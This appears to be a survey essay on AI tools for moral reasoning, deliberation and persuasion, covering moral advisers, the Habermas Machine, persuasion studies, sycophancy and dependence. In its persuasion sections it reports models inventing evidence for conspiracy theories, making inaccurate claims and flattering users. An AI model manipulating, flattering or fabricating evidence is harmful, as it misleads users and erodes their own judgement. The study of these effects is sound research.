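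Lara and Deckers limited their proposed AI to asking questions because they objected to what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which people simply do what a moral machine tells them. They argue that people disagree about which ethical theory to build into the machine, and that its designers may make mistakes. Moral progress would also stop if nobody could challenge the machine's values, and people would lose the habit of thinking morally. Lara and Deckers also doubt that a machine can make moral judgements at all. In their example, a man called Geoff, who has always eaten mussels, starts to cook some unfamiliar animals that look like them. If the animals spoke to him, he might be moved to stop. They argue that a computer would carry on because it works from parameters that somebody fixed in advance.

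This argument is also a problem for their own proposal, because an assistant that can't recognize what matters in a new situation can't ask about it. Their solution was to give the assistant large databases and the conclusions of experts in ethics. Language models have reduced the problem in practice. A current model would surely remark on talking shellfish, whether or not it feels anything.

Making the questions neutral is harder. Lara and Deckers want an assistant with no bias towards particular values, but Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that checking whether a judgement is ethically plausible already hints at moral content. So does choosing what to ask. "What would your father want?" and "How long can you keep this up?" are both fair questions, but they push Helen in opposite directions. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later expanded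 the design into SocrAI, a conversational bot that would also work by continuous questioning.

Forethought's *reflection scaffolding* is a more personal version of the same idea. The system would draw on a user's journals, voice notes and calendar, and let the user do most of the talking. It would help Helen separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want, then agree with her on small experiments and check back later. If she seemed to be in a mental health crisis, it would refer her to an expert. Many people already use ordinary chatbots for something like this, but the specialized system is a proposal. Forethought worries that the people who would gain most may be the least likely to try it, including decision-makers in governments and AI companies whose blind spots could affect everyone else.

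### Advice from a person's own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with someone who cares about recycling and wants to throw away an empty cup, but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. People often fall short of their own standards because they lack the time or information to meet them. The proposed adviser would gather the facts and apply the user's principles to them.

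The idea comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react to them. This observer would know every non-moral fact and be impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser depends on a particular person's values, so its conclusions have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." Users could enter their principles, answer questions so the system could infer them, or choose a version prepared by experts, such as a Catholic one. Basic filters would stop the adviser from recommending things like killing or theft.

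A weighted sum shows how such an adviser could work, though Giubilini and Savulescu don't prescribe a formula. Suppose Helen gives her father's independence 50 percent of the weight, his safety 30 percent, and her own health and job 20 percent. The adviser rates staying at home with visiting carers 9, 4 and 4 out of 10 on these, and the care home 3, 8 and 8. Staying at home scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.5, and the care home scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.5, so the adviser recommends that he stay at home.

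The weights are the weakest part of this method. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and that people don't always hold them explicitly. Helen may have chosen 50 percent because it sounded about right. With these ratings, staying at home wins only if independence gets more than 40 percent of the weight, so a small change in her answer could reverse the advice. If the adviser told her this instead of reporting only the winner, she could think about whether independence matters that much to her.

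### Good advice and better judgement

Lara and Deckers object that even if Helen follows the advice and it is right, she may be no better at making such decisions than before, because she didn't have to understand how her values led to the recommendation. If the adviser stopped working, she might make her next decision as poorly as if she had never used it.

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) compare two ways of helping someone learn a fact. When Rahij notices that it is raining, he can tell Sonja, who will believe him if she trusts him, or he can point out the window so that she sees for herself. Sonja learns the same fact either way, but Landes and colleagues argue that seeing for oneself is better in moral matters, because someone who understands why an act is wrong can also judge unfamiliar cases. They therefore want developers to build "inspiration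 machines", which help people reach their own conclusions, rather than "authority machines", which give people conclusions to follow.

Wording alone doesn't determine whether a machine tells people what to do or helps them think. "Are you sure you want to leave him alone in that house?" is a question, but Helen would hear it as an instruction. A flat recommendation could make her think if she treated it as something to argue with. Landes and colleagues accept that a lot depends on the user's attitude. Users have to take the machine seriously enough to think about what it says, but not so seriously that they simply obey.

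Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the adviser will sometimes recommend something its user finds hard to accept, and the user then has to reconsider either the principle or the intuition. In their example, the adviser tells a utilitarian to give away half their income. The utilitarian might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. Revising principles and intuitions in this way is the search for reflective equilibrium, and the adviser helps by supplying difficult cases.

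Landes and colleagues expect less reflection than this, because people tend to think their own values are better than other people's and so will probably trust advice that a machine has worked out from those values. This seems right for most advice, which won't surprise the user because it follows from what the user said. The reply works best for the occasional piece of advice that shocks the user.

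Giubilini and Savulescu could also reply that Helen's father benefits from a good decision even if she learns nothing from it. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, judges such tools by whether they lead to real moral improvement, whether they respect people's autonomy, and how they affect people's own moral skills. Berber concludes that no single approach does well on all three and recommends developing a variety. Helen will probably face this decision only once or twice in her life, so good advice may be all she needs, but a ministry that must set rules for one new antibiotic after another needs officials who understand why the last set of rules made sense.

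Berber also noted that all the proposals were speculative and knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an attempt to build one out of several language models. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, wrote that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special form of intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it. Any tool for moral enhancement would have to overcome this difficulty.

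### One statement for a group

Many decisions about values belong to more than one person. In the early 2000s, Americans began to argue about how to allocate kidneys for transplant. The existing system counted time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether it was unfair to older people or ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations, which led to a new formula with ten variables. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the result as widely praised, but they count the 20 years it took as a serious drawback. A ministry with a new antibiotic could not wait nearly that long.

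The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in democracy, where it is hard to count everyone equally, have as many people as possible take part, and have all of them think carefully. A large vote gives up careful thinking. Online forums let the loudest or best organized people dominate. Citizens' assemblies, in which a few randomly chosen people discuss an issue at length, can't include many people.

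The best-known attempt to get around this with AI is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people. It works like this:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
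2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32, each combining the opinions in a different way.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given the opinion that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group. The members then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
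5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements and runs its simulated election again. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose the question is whether the government should pay people who look after aging parents at home. Statement A would pay all of them, B would pay only those who give up a job to do it, and C would spend the money on care homes instead. Three people have these rankings:

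| Comparison | Person 1 (A, B, C) | Person 2 (B, C, A) | Person 3 (B, A, C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | B | B wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | B | B wins 3–0 |
| A or C | A | C | A | A wins 2–1 |

Statement B beats both of the others, so it wins. Person 1, who preferred A, can object in the critique round, perhaps because B gives nothing to people who never had a job to give up. The revised statement might then include those people.

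The machine can use the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. If there isn't, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of wins. It also keeps nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all the candidates. Suppose four of seven people want a compromise and three want something else. If the compromise comes in two wordings and each gets two first-choice votes, the rival statement wins on first choices with three. In head-to-head comparisons, either wording beats the rival 4–3.

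An earlier version of the machine combined predicted ratings instead of rankings. Ratings reward people who exaggerate how much they dislike something, which is harder to do with a ranking. The result also depends on the rule for combining the ratings. Suppose three people would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first statement has the higher total, 20 to 18, but the second wins if the rule is to go by the least satisfied person. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement, and whoever builds the machine has to make it before anyone has written an opinion.

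### Whether the machine works

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators got training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

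The machine's advantage over trained amateurs was modest, and the comparison had no critique round. Its speed may be the bigger advantage, because it wrote its statements in seconds while the human mediators took several minutes. A group of 155 raters who hadn't taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

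The critiques made a difference. In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have liked it more simply because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given them. Groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had used their critiques.

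Groups were also less divided after mediation, and support for the majority position increased. Agreement did not rise when participants simply read each other's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so an 80-20 split gives 60 points and an even split gives zero. They replicated their main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. Tessler and colleagues note that the machine weighted majority and minority opinions proportionally at first, but tended to give the minority too much weight after the critiques.

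### Agreement as a target

The researchers removed some of the machine's parts in turn to see which mattered most, and found that the simulated election increased people's approval the most. It predicts what each participant will like, so it is a human model of the same people whose approval measures its success. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about this situation. Participants' approval is good evidence that the machine found a statement they could accept, but weak evidence that the statement is wise or even accurate. If all five people in a group believe something false about what care homes cost, the process has no step designed to correct them.

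Other critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several of their arguments. Volpe says that searching for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work things out by talking to each other, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organized to produce consensus. The experiments lend this some support, since participants wrote privately to the machine and never discussed anything with each other. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it and bypasses the organizations that usually represent people. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support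 the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

Some systems show disagreement instead of downplaying it. On Pol.is, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. This shows what the groups disagree about and what they have in common, but it captures less of people's reasoning than a written exchange would.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but participants would not have to face objections themselves. It also moves from supporting people's deliberation towards handing it over to AI, and how far depends on how closely people check what their representatives agree to.

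### Disagreements with no middle

On some issues, no statement would satisfy both sides. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines radical moral disagreements as disputes, such as the one over abortion, in which the opposing views may each be coherent and people's positions are part of their identity. The researchers built a prototype called CONSIDER for people who want to face such a disagreement without the social risks of arguing with a neighbor, and it doesn't try to move their views toward the middle.

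The user first picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular military action was justified. An AI agent then asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct. Another agent uses the summary to create a profile of an opponent with fixed values, commitments and reasons. The user then talks with an agent that argues from this profile and tries to find out whether it and the user disagree about facts or about which values should come first. Finally, other models analyze the conversation, listing points of agreement and assessing how willing the user was to admit uncertainty.

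Fixing the opponent in advance is sensible because a system that invented objections as it went along might pick up the user's wording and mirror the user's view, or concede too easily. The final assessment is more questionable because people who know that a model is grading their humility can learn to sound humble.

The design is based on John Stuart Mill's three reasons for engaging with opposing views. The other side may be right, it may be wrong overall but have part of the truth, or it may be completely wrong, in which case arguing with it still helps people understand why they believe what they do. People can get all of these benefits without changing their minds.

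Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and identified several risks. Users might become more entrenched, treat the conversation as a debate to win, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. The opponents might all come from a narrow range of moral views, which would give only an appearance of variety. The prototype also can't look anything up, so it can't check factual claims. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet measured CONSIDER's effects on users.

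### Liking a tool and reasoning better

A person can enjoy using one of these tools and endorse what it produces without reasoning any better. The studies of the Habermas Machine measured which statements people preferred, how strongly they endorsed those statements, and how much their positions converged. Outside raters judged the quality of the machine's writing, not of the participants' thinking.

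*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which pairs of people who disagreed about a political issue chatted online. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. That person's partner reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the issue. This result is worthwhile and may make good reasoning easier, but the improvements were in how people felt about the conversation and each other.

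A change of opinion doesn't show whether an AI has helped someone deliberate, either. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues discuss earlier chatbots that try to move people towards the midpoint of a scale. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to a machine that seemed to know a lot, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. Someone who ends where they started may also have learned a great deal about why they hold their view.

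Better tests would measure what people can do. Researchers could ask Helen to state her father's best reason for staying at home and have him judge whether she got it right. They could plant a factual error in her brief and see whether she noticed it. They could also give her a new dilemma with a similar structure and check whether she applied the same principle or could explain why it didn't fit. These tests would be most useful some weeks later, with the tool switched off, because Lara and Deckers' main complaint about advice is that its benefits may disappear once the adviser is gone. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for controlled experiments on how well users understand their own and opposing views, and for longer studies of whether users become more willing and able to discuss those views with others.

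## When help with values becomes steering

Suppose Helen talks to an AI about her father for a week and then stops pressing him to move into a care home. The AI may have helped her work out what she owes him, or it may have talked her into a view that suits its developer or a company that sells visiting care. Her decision would be the same either way, and the AI would have needed much the same skill at predicting her reactions, so we have to look at how it changed her mind to tell whether it helped or steered her.

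### Four tests

One test is whether the influence works through reasons that Helen can inspect. An argument about fall rates passes because she can check the figures and whether they support the conclusion, but wearing her down with the same plea every evening fails. The test can go wrong when every reason is sound but someone has chosen them selectively. A chatbot run by the care home could tell her only true things, such as how often people in their eighties break a hip and how long her father might lie on the floor before anyone came. She could check each of these, but not the facts it left out, such as how often residents fall at the home. The test is also too strict in places, since a calm tone may help Helen think clearly without giving her a reason for anything.

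Another test is whether Helen would endorse the influence if she knew everything about it. The care home's chatbot fails this test, since she would be furious to learn how it chose its facts. But the test doesn't work when the influence has changed the standard she judges by. If a year of conversations has gradually convinced her that children owe their parents nothing, she may learn exactly how that happened and approve, because she now holds the view. Asking what she would have said a year ago isn't a good fix, because people often object in advance to changes of mind that they are later right to be glad about.

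Helen could also ask the AI for the best case for moving, then the best case for staying, and check whether it argues both equally well. This check works well for questions of value because nobody has to agree on the answer first, but it works badly for questions of fact. To pass, an AI would have to argue that astronauts never landed on the Moon as well as it argued that they did, so one that refused to invent evidence for a hoax would fail.

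The last test is whether she can easily leave. A hospital that made her talk to its chatbot before discharging her father would rightly fail, because people who can't leave have little defense against pressure. But a chatbot that calls her a wonderful daughter whatever she does would pass, because she can close the window at any time, even though she doesn't want to. The test also counts against an app that nags her to visit every Sunday, even if she set it up that way because she knows she makes excuses.

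No single test catches every case, but the tests miss different ones. The care home's chatbot uses checkable reasons and is easy to leave, so only the endorsement test and the other-side test catch it. The flattering chatbot would have argued for the other side if Helen had been on it, so the endorsement test has the best chance of catching it. We therefore have to rely most on the endorsement test, which is also the hardest to apply because nobody can yet tell a user everything about why a language model chose its words.

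### How AI changes minds

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion makes it look beneficial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described their theory and the evidence they found convincing, and the model responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The model persuaded people with good reasons that they could inspect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since studied theories about events that are still unfolding.

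The results of a much larger study are less reassuring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 language models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved participants 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point agreement scale. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

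Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person added less than one point, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Telling the models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked better. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction.

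Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The researchers used another model to check 466,769 claims and found 81 percent of them accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when the model was told to argue with information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

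Persuasion of this kind doesn't require a big laboratory either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. The Habermas Machine chooses its statements in a similar way, but it doesn't promote a side unless whoever runs it gives it one.

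*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters by letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place didn't significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

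In a typical 14-minute conversation, the AI made about 37 checkable claims, or one every 23 seconds. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who received more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to feel that the AI had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is a serious problem for the idea that inspectable reasons protect people, because nobody can check facts at that speed, even with every claim on the screen.

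The effects also extended to behavior. In one experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. When researchers followed up with participants in the attitude experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot probably won't permanently change anyone's politics. An assistant that somebody consults every day has many more chances to do so, but these experiments didn't test that.

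### Correcting a false belief or spreading one

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage when an AI argues. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either against it or for it. About 91 percent of the theories were false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and belief on a 100-point scale changed as follows:

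| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

On average, the first two versions spread a belief about as well as they corrected one. Participants found the model more collaborative and its arguments stronger when it promoted the theory. Very large changes in belief, however, were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while only 7 percent moved that far towards one.

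Simply telling the model to be accurate removed almost two-thirds of the effect of promoting the theory, partly because the model then didn't argue for it in about 15 percent of conversations. When it did, belief still rose, because the model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. The care home's chatbot does the same, and a fact-checker checking its claims one at a time would find nothing wrong.

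The fourth experiment shows why the other-side test shouldn't apply to facts. The researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. When instructed to argue for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 percent and more often argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points even among people assigned to hear the case for it. GPT-5.2 does worst of the four on the other-side test, even though it is the best one for a person unsure about chemtrails to talk to.

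Some participants had heard the AI argue for a theory. The researchers afterwards told them that the AI had misled them, and had a model rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is about as close as anyone has come to running the endorsement test, and the original influence failed it. But the rebuttal also came from a persuasive AI, so the drop below the starting level may reflect a second round of persuasion as well as the undoing of the first. Outside an experiment, people rarely get a rebuttal.

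An instruction to be accurate protects people much less on questions of value than on questions of fact. Helen is better off if a developer tells a model not to invent statistics about hip fractures, but no accuracy instruction covers how much the risk of a broken hip should count against her father spending his last years at home.

### Flattery

*Sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the opposite problem. The AI leaves alone or strengthens a view that a good adviser would have questioned. If Helen calls her brother selfish because he won't share the cost of visiting carers, a sycophantic AI agrees, while a better one might ask whether he can afford it.

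*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who got advice about a conflict with somebody else from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a model that wasn't sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic model were significantly less willing to try to repair the conflict. The effect didn't depend on whether people were vulnerable or new to the technology. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. The study measured only what people were willing to do, so some may have tried to repair the conflict anyway.

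In both experiments that compared the models, people rated the sycophantic one's responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. This makes sycophancy hard for competition to eliminate. Training on user ratings can also increase it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI found thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT had made a model more sycophantic. Goodhart's law applies here too, since an answer can earn a thumbs-up by pleasing someone without helping them.

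Flattery and persuasion can also work together. The 2026 experiments used conspiracy theories that participants already half believed. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model arguing for a theory may have seemed friendlier because it affirmed participants' judgement, while the model arguing against it had to challenge that judgement. An AI with an agenda would probably be more persuasive if it started from what its user already suspects.

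### When everyone asks the same adviser

An AI could pass all four tests with every user and still narrow the range of opinion in a society. Suppose a million people ask the same model about an aging parent, and it gives each of them a fair summary that happens to begin with the parent's independence. Some of them later write about what they decided, and developers train the next model on that writing. The next model is then more likely to begin with independence too. Views that begin with the family's duties become a little rarer among users and in the models' answers, even though nobody has been manipulated.

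*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) turns this loop into a mathematical model. It defines *lock-in* as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. People and AI each update their estimate of some quantity partly on the basis of the other's. What happens depends on the number of agents, *N*, and on two numbers for how far people and AI trust each other, λ₁ and λ₂. The critical point is where

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

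With 101 agents and both trust values at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. In simulations at that point, the group still tended towards the truth but became overconfident. If one trust value drops to 0.09, the product is 0.9 and the group converges on the truth. If it rises to 0.11, the product is 1.1, and in all 15 simulations at that level the group settled on a false value. This can be read as a feedback loop, like the one between a microphone and a speaker. Above the threshold, the AI amplifies the group's own opinion and returns it, and the group treats it as new evidence.

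The useful lesson is that a small increase in trust, which no single user would notice, can suddenly take a group from correcting its mistakes to entrenching them. The threshold falls as the group grows, and with 10,001 agents, trust values of 0.01 are enough. If the equation were literally true, a country of chatbot users would already be far past the threshold, so it probably omits things that protect real societies, such as people arguing with their neighbors, using different models and running into facts that contradict their beliefs.

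These simulations show what follows from their assumptions, and testing those assumptions would require measuring trust between people and AI. The simulations also concern an estimate with a true value, while there may be no true answer to how much a daughter owes her father. Even then, a loss of variety in people's answers would matter, because people who are unsure about such a question need others who answer it differently. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes loss of diversity across a group as the sign to watch for, and researchers could track it for values as well as facts.

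### What the developers promise

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviors. Read literally, that would have ruled out correcting a conspiracy theory. By February 2025, in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the principle had become "Seek the truth together". Models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda, which still allows a model to tell users that they are wrong.

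In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as that is safe and feasible, and rules out the use of its models for manipulation. The latest revision listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), from August 2026, clarifies, among other things, how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This bears on flattery, because letting a false premise stand is an easy way to please somebody.

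Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The blogger learntechmaury, in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage saying that Anthropic wants Claude to "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions". This is close to the other-side test and has the same strength and weakness. Balance is a good rule for discussing whether the state should pay people who care for their parents, but a bad one for discussing whether the state spreads chemtrails.

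Both promises have gaps. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models, and the company notes that some models built for specialized uses don't fully fit it. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow its customization rules, but it only requires them to follow its usage policies. So the promises may cover the care home's chatbot least, even though the care home has the clearest motive to steer Helen.

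A model may also break the rules its developer wrote. *SpecEval* audited 16 models from six companies against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on Anthropic's. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's but did worse on some key statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. In the more recent conspiracy experiments, OpenAI's model did better than Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't argue for the theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did when told to, and about 41 percent of its claims in those conversations were false. Published principles are useful mainly because outsiders can test a model against them.

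### Whether an AI can be neutral about values

The case for neutrality is that people manage it in some roles. A good mediator or reference librarian helps someone decide without saying what they would do themselves. OpenAI wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* says it would be doing if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. An article in Lawfare traces Anthropic's preference for balanced perspectives over advocacy to the political liberalism of John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with very different worldviews could all accept. On this view, an AI can lay out the arguments for Helen's father's independence and for his safety without recommending either.

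The case against AI help with values is that someone has already chosen how the question is framed. The Lawfare article points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony above individual autonomy. Some families would ask what the family should do about its eldest member, and neither Helen's preferences nor her father's would settle it. An AI that opens with "What matters most to you?" sides against those traditions from the start. Anthropic accepts that its framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

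The second answer is right about complete neutrality, but the first is still useful. An AI can be fair between moving and staying without being neutral about who should decide, and on most days that fairness is what Helen needs. It isn't enough when people dispute the frame itself, but a developer can then at least have the model name the frame it is using and offer to start from another. If Helen's brother thinks the decision belongs to the whole family, he should be able to get help thinking it through on those terms. The developer still chooses which frames the model offers and which comes first, and hundreds of millions of people may get the same choice. It would therefore be better if several developers chose differently, even if each thought its own default was the fairest.

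## Whether people come to depend on AI judgement

An AI could treat Helen fairly in every conversation and still leave her less able, or less willing, to make the next decision herself. People call this dependence, but the word covers at least three things. *Reliance* is choosing to use a tool one could do without. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through leaving its exercise to a machine. *Ceding authority* is letting a machine decide. Any of them can happen without the other two:

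| | Reliance | Deskilling | Ceding authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation** | A taxi driver who knows the city uses an app to avoid traffic | A driver gives up the app after ten years and keeps getting lost | A courier who knows a better route has to follow the app's |
| **Diagnosis** | A radiologist uses software as a second pair of eyes | A doctor misses more growths on days when the software is off | A system screens patients' eyes with no specialist checking |
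| **Moral choice** | Helen asks a chatbot for objections she could have got from her brother | A manager who always asked a chatbot what was fair now decides alone, and badly | A hospital binds its capable ethics committee to a program's choice of who gets NG1 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial of an eye-screening system on 900 people with diabetes. The system caught 87 percent of the cases of eye disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the people without it.

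Reliance is usually harmless because people can stop, as a taxi driver can switch off a navigation app. Losing a skill can be harmless too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think a lost skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. Moral judgement fits this description about as well as any skill could. People also need it to notice when a moral adviser is wrong, whereas a ship's crew will eventually discover a GPS fault when they arrive in the wrong place.

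### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and McCain, then at Anthropic, and two outside researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that people were giving up their judgement to AI. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Anthropic gives the example of someone who is thinking of quitting a job. Claude might give them a wrong idea of what other work would suit them, or lead them to put titles and pay above the creative work they care about. They might also send a cover letter exactly as Claude wrote it, even though it leaves out what drives them.

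Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The last column below applies the severe rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

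| Distortion of | What counts as "none" | What counts as "severe" | Severe rate | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 |
| Value judgements | The AI helps users clarify their own values | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
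| Actions | The user stays in control, and the AI helps only with minor or technical tasks | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 2,100, 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 in which someone might be letting an AI make their moral judgements for them. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

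These figures count worrying conversations, not people harmed by AI. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). The researchers found no such case for value judgements. They think the true numbers are higher, because they saw each conversation separately, and someone who regrets taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

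The grader's mistakes could also make the numbers too high. If, for example, it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 5,000 as a severe distortion of value judgement, it would produce 20,000 false alarms a day, about two-fifths of the 48,000. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A grader that marked every conversation "mild" would meet it except where the human's grade was "severe". They also caution against treating the rates as precise.

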